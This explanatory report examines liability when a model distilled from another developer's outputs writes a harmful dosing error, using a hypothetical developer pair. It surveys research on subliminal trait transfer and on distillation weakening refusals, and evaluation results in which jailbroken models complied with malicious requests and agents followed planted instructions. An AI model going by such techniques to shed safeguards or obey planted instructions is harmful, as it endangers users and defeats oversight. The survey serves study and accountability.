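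The effect also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues dispute the title's claim because full training also produced the effect in their experiments, though it needed orders of magnitude more data than training a small add-on did.

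Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that a student's behaviour can depend on its system prompt, is more useful to an investigator. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% before training. An examiner who tests Birch's student without the clinic's actual instructions could therefore miss the behaviour that injured the patient. The joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China raises a similar concern, that Chinese models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

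Most of this research is about preferences, and a wrong dose is a specific error. The nearest experiment is one by Zhang and Chen, who trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes. The student began from the same weights as the teacher had, before the teacher learned this error, and it copied the teacher's outputs only on handwritten digits. In a very narrow network, the student made the error about 41% as often as the teacher. In wider networks it did so less, and in convolutional networks, a standard design for images, almost never. (The quantum networks that are the paper's main subject passed on nearly all of the error.)

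These are tiny networks, but the result doesn't support the claim that Alder's 394,000 exchanges about other subjects taught Birch's student a wrong methotrexate schedule. In Anthropic's experiments, dangerous capabilities did pass through exchanges that contained little about them, but those capabilities were broad skills rather than single facts. The 6,000 answers about doses are a better place to look for the source of the error.

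### Whether safeguards carry over

The patient's injury came from something the student wrote, but in other cases the complaint will be that the student failed to refuse a request. For example, Birch's student might help someone write malware when Alder's model would have declined. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" their teachers' safeguards, but it gave no experiment in support. In July, Sokhansanj treated the question as open and suggested that CAISI study whether distillation "transfers or strips away safeguards".

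A student model is likely to lose some of its teacher's safeguards. Filters and monitoring run on the teacher developer's systems, so saved answers can't include them. The student can learn to refuse from the teacher's answers, but only if its developer collects and keeps the refusals, and a developer that wants a more compliant model may delete them. Distillation can also weaken refusals that the student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this in several model families, even when the training tasks were harmless.

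A student can also inherit a teacher's weakened refusals from training data that contains no harmful requests. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of two models so that they refused less often. Each altered model answered up to 1,000 harmless questions, and the researchers trained copies of the original model on the answers. For comparison, they trained other copies on the unaltered model's answers to the same questions. They then sent every model 100 harmful requests.

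With the strongest alteration, the Qwen teacher complied with 92 of the requests and its student with 60. The unaltered teacher complied with 4 and its student with 6. The share of the teacher's change that reached the student was therefore

(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) ≈ 0.61

For Llama 2, the student picked up about a third of the teacher's change when the alteration was strongest, and almost none when it was mild. The teacher and student shared a base model in every case, so these figures are probably too high for a pair like Alder and Birch.

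Safeguards can also pass in the other direction. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained small models on safe answers written by a model from another family. One student became 14.3 percentage points safer on the paper's measure, but when the two models swapped roles, the other student lost 22.6 points on reasoning. A developer in Birch's position could therefore use another company's model to teach its student to refuse, though the student might lose some ability.

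The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all distilled American models. In CAISI's tests with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

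There is less evidence about Moonshot's Kimi models. In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that covered capabilities and censorship but not refusals. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

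Z.ai's results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak, and that no publicly available attack hijacked it. But the model refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that were not framed as openly malicious, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did.

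GLM-5.2 did better than it should have if distillation always removed safeguards. But these evaluations can't show where any of the weaknesses came from, because CAISI compared finished products from different companies, which differ in base model, training data and safety effort. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the American models also ran with external filters, which a student model could not have learned. Anthropic is probably right that a teacher's full set of safeguards rarely survives distillation, because some of them were never in the outputs. As Sokhansanj points out, nobody has publicly measured how much distillation between companies adds to the problem.

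### The control student

An examiner can find out directly what Alder's outputs did by training Birch's student again without them. The retrained model, called a control student, starts from the same base model and goes through the rest of the same training. The examiner gives both models the same dosing questions, with the clinic's system prompt, and has a pharmacist mark the answers.

Suppose the student gets 5% of the answers wrong and the control gets 1% wrong. The excess share, the part of the student's error rate that goes away without Alder's outputs, is

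(5 − 1) / 5 = 80%

If the control gets 3% wrong, the share is (5 − 3) / 5 = 40%. A civil claimant in the United States normally has to prove that causation is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. If a court treats the excess share as that probability, the patient succeeds on this point in the first case and fails in the second. The patient succeeds only when the control's error rate is below 2.5%, half the student's. US courts have used similar reasoning about drugs. In 1995, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a federal appeals court asked whether a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

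The number of questions matters. The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals for a test of 1,000 questions.

| Student's errors | Control's errors | Excess share | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) | 80% | 61% to 90% |
| 50 (5%) | 30 (3%) | 40% | 6% to 62% |

The range in the second row includes values above and below 50%, so Alder couldn't treat the result as conclusive. With only 100 questions, even the first comparison would be five errors against one, a difference chance could easily produce.

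The parties are also likely to argue about what should replace Alder's answers in the control's training data. If Birch leaves them out, the control may be bad at answering questions of any kind and make dosing errors for that reason. It makes more sense to ask what Birch would have done without Alder's answers. If it would have bought answers to the same 400,000 questions from pharmacists or from a rival of Alder's, the control should be trained on those. A rival's answers might contain the same mistake, in which case using Alder's made no difference.

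Another comparison trains a student on Alder's answers with the wrong doses corrected. This isolates the effect of the errors, though the student isn't strictly a control because it still learns from Alder's model. König and colleagues' experiment had a similar design, since both groups of students learned from the same teacher and only the alteration differed. Comparing against corrected answers would suit a claim that Alder's answers were defective, whereas the control student tests whether using Alder's answers at all made a difference.

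### Why the excess share is not the probability of causation

The excess share is based only on each model's total errors, and the same totals can arise in different ways. Suppose the student gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong and the control gets 10 wrong. If the control's 10 errors are all among the student's 50, then 40 of the student's errors, or 80%, depend on Alder's outputs. If none of them are, then Alder's outputs corrected all 10 and introduced 50 new errors, so all of the student's errors depend on those outputs.

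The excess share is therefore a minimum, at least for an error picked at random from the 50. With a control error rate of 3%, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A result of 40% doesn't prove the patient's case, but it also doesn't show that Alder's outputs probably made no difference.

In a drug case the argument usually has to stop there, because nobody can find out whether the same patient would have fallen ill without the drug. With models, the examiner can compare the two lists of errors question by question and put the clinic's exact request to each model a thousand times. If the student writes "once a day" in 30% of its drafts and the control does so in 2%, the excess share for this request is 93%. If the control's rate is 25% instead, the share is only 17%, even when the average over all dosing questions is 80%. The result for the clinic's own request is much better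 evidence about this patient than that average.

Some uncertainty remains even then. Both models choose their words partly at random, so nobody can know what the control would have written that day. Training is also partly random, so two students trained on the same file can differ. The examiner should therefore train several students with Alder's answers and several without. They should use Birch's original file rather than collect new answers from Alder's model, because Nief and colleagues found that randomness in generating the data affected the result much more than randomness in training.

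Finally, Birch's base model may already have learned from Alder's answers posted on the web. The control would then have learned from them too, and the comparison would understate Alder's influence.

### What the test costs, and cheaper evidence

Birch's training on the 400,000 exchanges took about 10²¹ FLOP. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, repeating the training would take about 700 chip-hours and cost about $2,100. Training five student models with Alder's answers and five without them would cost about $21,000, plus the engineers' and pharmacists' time, which is affordable in a dispute over $1 million.

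The test is affordable only because Birch can start again from its saved base model. Removing Alder's text from the base model's training data would mean repeating that training as well, which would cost about $10 million at the same prices, ten times the patient's loss. The test also depends on Birch having kept the base model, the file and the training script.

The examiner should start with the checks that take less work. They can search the 6,000 dose answers for those about methotrexate and count how many are wrong. They can also give the clinic's request to Birch's base model and, if Alder still has it, to the version of Alder's model that Birch used. If Alder's model never writes "once a day" and the base model often does, Alder's outputs are an unlikely source.

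Data attribution goes further by estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular output. One common method calculates which change in the model's weights would make the harmful sentence more likely, then measures how closely the change produced by each training example matches it. If the highest-ranked examples are 40 of Alder's answers that describe methotrexate as a daily drug, the patient has a strong lead.

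The ranking is still an estimate, and it may mislead when many examples teach the same thing. Removing any one of the 40 would change little, even if removing all of them might correct the error. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that even when researchers trace a behaviour to the right data, the connection between them may remain unclear if they look unrelated.

Other methods look for hidden traits directly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tries to put the effects of such data into words. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits without any training data, by comparing the student's weight changes with directions in the base model that represent particular words. This could help if Birch has lost its file. But this research usually tests simple preferences, such as a favourite animal,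 and a wrong schedule for one drug may be much harder to detect.

Attribution is most useful for deciding which control student to train. If the ranking points to the 40 methotrexate answers, Birch can remove just those, repeat the last stage of training for about $2,100 a run, and see whether the new student still writes "once a day".

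## Claims against the developer of the student model

The patient's lawyers would probably sue Birch first. Birch chose the 400,000 exchanges, trained the student on them and sold it to clinics for drafting medication instructions, and it could have prevented the overdose at any of those stages. A claim against Birch is also easier to prove. Nobody needs a watermark test or a control student to show that Birch made its own model, so the patient can sue before anyone knows where the error came from. (The clinic is an obvious defendant too, since its nurse approved the draft without checking it.)

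In the United States, the patient could sue for both strict product liability and negligence. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, although a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claims against a chatbot company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

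### A design-defect claim

To hold Birch strictly liable, the patient must prove that the student model is a product, that it was defective when Birch sold it, and that the defect caused the injury.

Birch could argue that it sells a service, because clinics send text to its servers and get text back. That argument would probably be weaker if Birch delivered a copy of the model for clinics to run on their own computers. Courts in different states may well disagree on this.

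If the student is a product, the patient probably has to argue that its design is defective. Calling the error a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the intended design, would avoid any argument about better designs. A contaminated part can cause such a defect, and 40 wrong answers in a training file are similar to contamination. But lawyers generally use the term for a flaw in one particular item, such as a cracked bottle, so Ramakrishnan thinks that even a model's worst misbehaviour probably doesn't qualify. Every clinic gets the same 70 billion weights from Birch, with the same tendency to write "once a day".

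In most states that means identifying a reasonable alternative design whose benefits would have outweighed its costs. Suppose clinics use Birch's student for 10,000 methotrexate instructions a year, and it writes "once a day" in 1% of them. Staff catch 97 of the 100 errors, and the other three each cause a $1 million injury. A program that compares every draft with a drug database would remove 90% of the errors and cost $300,000 a year. The expected saving is

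0.9 × 3 × $1 million = $2.7 million

or nine times the cost. Birch would have trouble defending a design without the check.

The patient could also criticise the training. A pharmacist could check the 6,000 dose answers in 200 hours, at two minutes each, which costs $20,000 at $100 an hour. The examiner may also have already retrained the student on corrected answers to trace the error. If the retrained model no longer writes "once a day" and does everything else as well as before, the patient can use it again here as a working example of a safer design.

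Some states ask instead whether the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Ramakrishnan calls this arguably the only truly strict form of liability for design, but adds that courts could often reach the same result by inferring carelessness from the accident. An instruction to take a weekly drug every day is less safe than what a clinic expects from a product sold for writing such instructions. Birch would answer that everyone knows language models make mistakes. Whether that defense succeeds could depend on how Birch advertised the student.

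Finally, the safer design must have been able to prevent this overdose. If a student model trained on corrected answers still writes "once a day" just as often, the lack of a pharmacist's review didn't cause the injury, although the lack of a database check still could have.

### The defence that the flaw came from the teacher

Suppose Birch finds the 40 wrong answers and says that the fault is Alder's. Courts have rejected this kind of defence for physical goods. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a case about failed brakes, the California Supreme Court held that a carmaker can't escape strict liability by tracing a defect to a part that another company supplied. Unlike the injured driver, the carmaker chooses its suppliers and can bargain with them over who pays for bad parts.

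Courts have not decided whether training text counts as a part. Birch could point out that its student contains none of Alder's weights or code, and that Alder's answers are more like a textbook than a brake cylinder. That argument might matter a great deal to Alder, but it would hardly help Birch. If the answers are not a part, Birch created the flaw itself by training on them, just as a carmaker would by copying a rival's bad brake design.

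Birch's duty to the patient also doesn't depend on how it got the exchanges. A licence might give Birch a right to recover some of the damages from Alder, and using false accounts might leave it with no such right. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system acted autonomously. Birch could still present evidence about Alder's answers, but it couldn't avoid liability by saying that the student model picked up the error on its own.

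Alder's role matters more to negligence, because it affects what Birch should have suspected. The leading case is *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a wheel that Buick had bought from another manufacturer collapsed because its wooden spokes were defective. New York's highest court held that buying from a reputable supplier did not relieve Buick of its duty to inspect the wheel, and that a maker must take more care when danger is more probable. By analogy, Birch could accept Alder's answers about holiday destinations with little checking, but needed to check its answers about doses, however good Alder's reputation.

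### A negligence claim

Birch's duty of care is easy to establish because the overdose was a physical injury and Birch could foresee that a wrong instruction might hurt someone. If the error had only cost the clinic money or distressed a patient who noticed it in time, the claim would be much harder to establish, because US negligence law protects against purely economic and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer.

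Proving carelessness takes more work. The patient may need Birch's test records, its emails about the release and an expert to interpret them, and the cost could push the patient to accept a low settlement. Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction should be enough evidence of carelessness for a jury to find against the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. No court is reported to have adopted this rule for AI models, but it builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from some kinds of accident.

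A wrong dose might not count as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan's main examples are chatbots that encourage suicide or confirm a psychotic user's delusions. The article suggests several definitions, including behaviour that would be an intentional tort or crime in a human, behaviour that violates society's clear safety expectations, and behaviour contrary to the developer's specific intentions. A pharmacist who writes "daily" for "weekly" is usually just careless, so the first definition doesn't fit. The other two do, at least if Birch meant the student to follow the prescription. But a court might hesitate to call the error a malfunction if the student made it once in 100,000 drafts, since an occasional mistake is consistent with careful development.

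On causation, it is not enough that Birch's model produced the instruction. The patient must show that Birch's carelessness, rather than just its decision to sell a model, made the difference. Suppose the careless act was failing to test the student on methotrexate, and the student writes "once a day" in 1% of drafts. The chance that n test drafts would include at least one error is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 20 drafts this is about 18%, and with 300 it is about 95%. It passes 50% at 69 drafts. If a careful developer would have run 300, testing would more likely than not have exposed the error. If reasonable care required only 20, it probably wouldn't have, and Birch could escape liability even though it ran none. (This assumes that Birch would have fixed an error it found.)

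Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability, argues that this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers because their models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax proof of causation once a claimant shows clear carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman fell ill after taking a drug at twice the maximum recommended dose. The appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. A patient with strong evidence that Birch skipped obvious tests could use this reasoning, although other courts are not always as lenient.

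The nurse's mistake probably doesn't release Birch from liability, though it may affect how much Birch pays. Birch sold the student model to produce drafts for busy staff, and it could foresee that somebody would approve one without reading it properly.

### The case for negligence and its limits

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules partly because it covers more cases. If thieves take Birch's weights, or Birch gives them away, there may be no commercial sale to support a product liability claim, but Birch could still be liable for carelessness.

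A second argument against strict liability is that it could lead developers to remove useful abilities when they can't charge for all the benefits. For example, a model that finds security flaws also helps many people who never pay its developer. If the developer had to pay for every misuse regardless of fault, it might remove the ability. Economists who support strict liability answer that governments can subsidise useful activities separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that any subsidy could be precise enough to preserve particular abilities in particular circumstances. The argument against strict liability seems weaker for Birch, which can charge clinics for much of the benefit of its drafts.

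The possibility of bankruptcy is also an argument for negligence over strict liability. Suppose Birch is worth $20 million. It can release an update cautiously, with a 1% chance of causing $100 million in injuries, or cheaply, with a 1% chance of causing $500 million. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt Birch, so the prospect of paying damages gives it no reason to choose the cautious release. Under negligence, it has a reason, because the extra care might persuade a jury that it owes nothing. The argument is sound about Birch's incentives, but if the jury were persuaded, the injured patients would get nothing from Birch, whereas under strict liability they would at least share $20 million.

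Liability's most serious limit, which Ramakrishnan acknowledges, is that it can discourage developers from looking for problems. A test that finds dosing errors lets Birch fix them, but it also gives a future claimant evidence that Birch knew about them, and may support punitive damages. Records of where training data came from create the same problem, since a developer that buys 400,000 answers from a vendor without asking who wrote them has less to disclose if it is sued. Strict liability wouldn't solve this, because evidence that the model caused harm would still be costly to the developer. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts need to check developers before any harm occurs.

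### What reasonable care requires

No court has yet said what a careful developer does when it trains a model on another developer's outputs, so courts would have to work from general principles. They could do this without understanding the student's 70 billion weights. Ramakrishnan notes that in cases about car design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the overall accident rate. Similar evidence for a student model would cover at least five precautions.

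For each exchange, Birch should record the name and version of the teacher model, the date, and the account or dataset it came from. These details are easy to record during collection but may be impossible to recover later. If Alder announces that one version of its model confused weekly and daily drugs, Birch can use the records to find the affected answers. For downloaded datasets, Birch has to check more than the description, since Adhikesaven and colleagues found dependencies that the models' developers hadn't known about. If Birch can't establish who or what wrote the 6,000 dose answers, it can leave them out, since they make up only 1.5% of the file.

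**Filtering.** A program can compare the dose answers with a drug database and send those that disagree to a pharmacist, which should cost less than having the pharmacist read all 6,000. Birch shouldn't rely on Alder's model to check its own answers, because it may fail to detect its own errors. General quality filtering, such as removing duplicates and garbled text, would not catch a fluent answer with the wrong dosing schedule.

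**Testing for inherited faults.** Birch should ask the base model and the student the same questions and look for errors that appeared during training. The tests should include the system prompt that clinics use, since Nief and colleagues found that a trait could almost vanish when they removed the system prompt. Birch should run more tests where errors are more dangerous. For drugs such as methotrexate, where an error in the dosing schedule can be fatal, a few hundred drafts per drug would be a modest precaution.

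Training on Alder's answers doesn't give Birch Alder's filters or monitoring, so Birch has to build its own. After Anthropic's public warning in February 2026, a developer would struggle to claim it expected a teacher's safeguards to carry over. Building safeguards is especially important before Birch releases a model's weights, because it can monitor and correct a model on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies.

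**Warning deployers.** Birch should tell the clinic which drugs it did not test and that staff must compare each draft with the prescription. It should also disclose that the student learned partly from another company's model, so that the clinic can act if that company reports a fault. But a warning is not a substitute for a safer design that Birch could reasonably have adopted. If a $300,000 check would have prevented most of the injuries, telling nurses in the user manual to be careful is a poor substitute for it.

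A court would decide how many of these precautions to demand based on the student model's purpose. They would be excessive for a model that suggests names for pets.

### Faults that filtering cannot catch

Sometimes no reader could find the fault in the training file, because a trait can pass through text that has no visible connection to it. Suppose a pharmacist reads all 6,000 dose answers and finds them correct, but the student still wrongly writes "once a day". Birch then has a good answer to the claim that it didn't filter the file. Even if it had skipped the review, it could argue that the review would have found nothing, so skipping it caused no harm.

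That doesn't show that Birch took reasonable care overall. Testing the finished student for wrong doses works whatever their cause, and so does checking each draft against a database. If filtering fails to stop an error that anyone can recognise once it appears, that is usually a reason to test more.

The harder case is a fault that testing also misses, perhaps because it appears only with an unusual combination of drugs. Weil argues that negligence law can't deal with failures that current science can't predict or prevent, because a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no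 case in which an AI developer had defended itself against a claim about a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI argued that it had tested its model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan's answer works best when the remaining risk is large and the developer knows about it. If Birch trained a medical model on text of unknown origin and could not test it properly, a jury could reasonably find that Birch should not have sold it to clinics. But if Birch took every precaution above and the remaining risk was one serious injury in ten million drafts, selling the student model might be reasonable, and the injured patient would then lose a negligence claim. Weil is right that only strict liability would compensate the patient here.

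Birch could not easily claim that hidden faults were unforeseeable, at least for a model trained now, because Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in July 2025. A developer can know that some trait might pass to its student model without knowing which one.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

If the injury happened in the European Union, the patient could avoid much of the argument about fault. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software and AI. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that, after a recent one-day correction, the rules cover products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 8, 2026. If Birch sold its student model by that date, the 1985 rules, which do not mention software, would govern the claim. A substantially retrained version released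 later would probably come under the new rules.

The Directive compensates individuals for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property and private data. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The patient's injury therefore qualifies, while the clinic's lost business does not. If the clinic had sold the student under its own name, it could count as a manufacturer as well. (Separate rules cover makers of components, which could matter to Alder.)

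Under European law, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product and how people would foreseeably use it. Most US states require the patient to prove that a better design existed, but European law doesn't. Birch could argue that nobody can expect a language model to be perfect, but that argument is weaker because Birch sold this one for writing instructions that patients follow.

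*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is still under their control, including through missing updates. Suppose Alder corrects its methotrexate error in March and announces this publicly. If Birch still runs the student on its own servers in June and hasn't fixed the same error, a court could hold that the failure to update made the product defective.

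#### Disclosure and presumptions

The patient may not know what is in Birch's training file. But if the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order Birch to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Reed Smith adds that courts can require the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, so Birch might have to list the methotrexate answers and their sources rather than hand over 400,000 raw exchanges. Countries differ on the details. Denmark's draft law lets courts order parties to create new documents that organise existing information, and Finland's does not let courts enforce disclosure with fines.

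If Birch refuses to disclose evidence that the court has ordered, the court presumes that the student was defective. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry about developers that avoid creating records, though only partly, since Birch can't disclose a record it never made. Courts also presume a defect in some other cases, and Freeman and colleagues describe the main ones, which would help this patient considerably:

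- **An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.** The doctor prescribed a weekly dose and the student wrote a daily one. This is a strong candidate, although no court has yet decided how the phrase applies to language models.
- **Damage typical of the defect.** If the student is defective, a court can presume that the defect caused the injury when the two typically go together. Bone marrow damage is a well-known result of taking methotrexate every day.
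- **Excessive technical difficulty.** If the patient still faces excessive difficulties in proving the case after disclosure, it may be enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording, which may conflict with the Directive.

Birch can try to rebut all of these. It could show, for instance, that the patient had misread a correct instruction.

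In most EU countries, Birch could also try the development-risk defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect at the relevant time. The defence raises the same problem as negligence does with faults that filtering can't catch, but its standard is stricter. Birch can't rely on its own ignorance of the defect or argue that a reasonable company wouldn't have spent enough on testing to find it. If asking the student model about methotrexate 300 times would have revealed the error, the defect was discoverable. According to Freeman and colleagues, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and six other countries had chosen to keep the defence by August 2026, sometimes with exceptions. Finland's draft leaves it out.

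#### Open-source models

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new act contains the same exception. The exception wouldn't protect Birch, which sells its student to clinics. It might protect a university group that trained the same model on the same exchanges and published the weights for free. But a company that then built those weights into a product for clinics would be liable as the manufacturer, even if it had never heard of Alder.

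The exception depends on commercial activity, not just price, so a developer that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services can't safely assume it is exempt.

#### The state of national laws

The Directive takes effect through national laws, and four days before the deadline many countries are behind. The table combines Reed Smith's August 2026 survey with Nicolas's report that the Bundestag passed the German act in October.

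| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed by August | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Law passed in October | Germany |
| Draft law in August | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps in August | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress in August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

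Some of these countries have since made progress. Austria, for example, held a consultation on a draft law until November 12. But as of December 4, its government had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

Because of the delay, an Austrian patient injured next week might have to sue Birch under the old law, since a directive doesn't by itself create duties for private companies. Austrian courts would have to interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows. A German patient with the same injury could rely on the new act.

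### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

European courts have not yet applied the new rules to a language model, but German judges have rejected a defence similar to blaming the teacher model for a flaw. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. Google said its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web.

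*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect participant, liable for other people's false statements only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The court held that an AI overview is different because it combines its sources into a new text instead of just listing results. In this case, the text made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, the court held it responsible for the text as its own. The court also refused Google the leniency that search engines enjoy, reasoning that people don't need AI summaries to use the internet. It rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves.

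The judges were also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. *German ruling declares Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews* (2026), a repost of The Decoder's coverage, explains that the source websites had never made the false statements. The same could happen with a student model. If Alder's answers were all correct and Birch's training somehow turned them into "once a day", a rule that excused Birch would leave the patient without a claim against either developer.

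The ruling is only an analogy, however, because it is an interim order to stop repeating false claims about businesses and awards no damages for a physical injury. Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal. Other German courts have reached similar results on different legal grounds, including a Hamburg court in a case about a chatbot's invented statement. The Federal Court of Justice may consider the question in an appeal from Hamm.

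Another difference is that Google both ran the model and showed its answers to the public, whereas Birch made the student model and the clinic gave the model's text to the patient. The Munich court emphasised control of the algorithms, which favours holding Birch liable. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a Canadian case in which Air Canada had to honour a discount promised by its website chatbot, after arguing unsuccessfully that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That reasoning fits the clinic better than Birch, because Air Canada was liable as the business that used the chatbot to deal with its customers.

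## Claims against the teacher's developer as supplier of a part

The patient's lawyers will want to know whether they can also sue Alder, in case Birch can't pay a judgment. Character.AI, a chatbot company that families had sued over the deaths of teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). The claim against Alder is probably strongest if Alder sold or licensed its answers to Birch, because Alder then chose to supply them and could have asked what they were for. Neither is true if Birch took them without permission.

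### The component-parts doctrine

In a sale, Alder's role looks like that of a company that supplies one part of another company's product. Under the US component-parts doctrine, the maker of a sound part is generally not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product. The usual statement of the rule is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that courts often adopt but don't have to follow. Under section 5, the supplier of a part is liable in two situations:

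1. The part was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the design of the product, the integration made the product defective, and the product's defect caused the harm.

In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted section 5 in a case about a factory that made microwave ovens. Komatsu had supplied six metal presses, each with infrared beams that stopped the line if anyone reached through them. The factory's layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beams, so the line could run only with those beams off. A worker reached in to clear scrap, and the press crushed his hand. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu because the press was not unreasonably dangerous when it left Komatsu's factory. A federal appeals court then asked the Tennessee court whether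 state law included the doctrine in section 5. The Tennessee court answered that it did, and that every court to face the question had adopted it.

The main reason for the rule is that a parts maker would otherwise have to study every customer's product and second-guess its designers. Alder, for example, might have to hire pharmacists because one customer sells to clinics, and aircraft engineers because another writes maintenance manuals.

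That reason no longer applies once the supplier takes part in the design. According to the official comments on section 5, a supplier substantially participates if it designs a part specifically for the customer's product, helps change the product to accept the part, or plays a large role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the customer's specifications isn't enough, and neither is technical advice by itself.

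### Raw materials and informed buyers

Suppliers of raw materials have similar protection. In *Miller v. DuPont* (1992), which the Supreme Court of Tennessee discusses, a federal court held that the supplier of a sound raw material had no duty to anticipate how the maker of a medical device might make it dangerous. According to the comments on section 5, a basic material such as sand or gravel can't have a defective design, but its supplier is still liable if the material is contaminated.

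The protection also depends on the buyer turning the material into something else. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016), the Supreme Court of California let a foundry worker sue companies whose materials allegedly gave off harmful fumes and dust when the foundry used them as intended. He claimed that the materials themselves had injured him, not a finished product made from them. Alder would be in a similar position if the clinic's nurses had read its answers directly and followed one.

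Under a separate rule, the supplier of a hazardous material normally has to warn the people who will come into contact with it, but can sometimes leave this to a well-informed buyer. The leading California case is *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). Special Electric had arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. Traces of the crocidolite ended up in pipes that carried no warning, and William Webb, who handled the pipes in a warehouse, developed a fatal cancer.

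Johns-Manville, the buyer, had known about the dangers of asbestos since the 1930s. The jury still assigned 18% of the fault to the supplier, Special Electric, and 49% to Johns-Manville, and the Supreme Court of California held that the trial judge was wrong to overturn the verdict. A supplier can rely on an informed buyer to warn others only if it is reasonable to expect the buyer to do so. That depends on how dangerous the material is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on and how practical it would be for the supplier to warn people directly.

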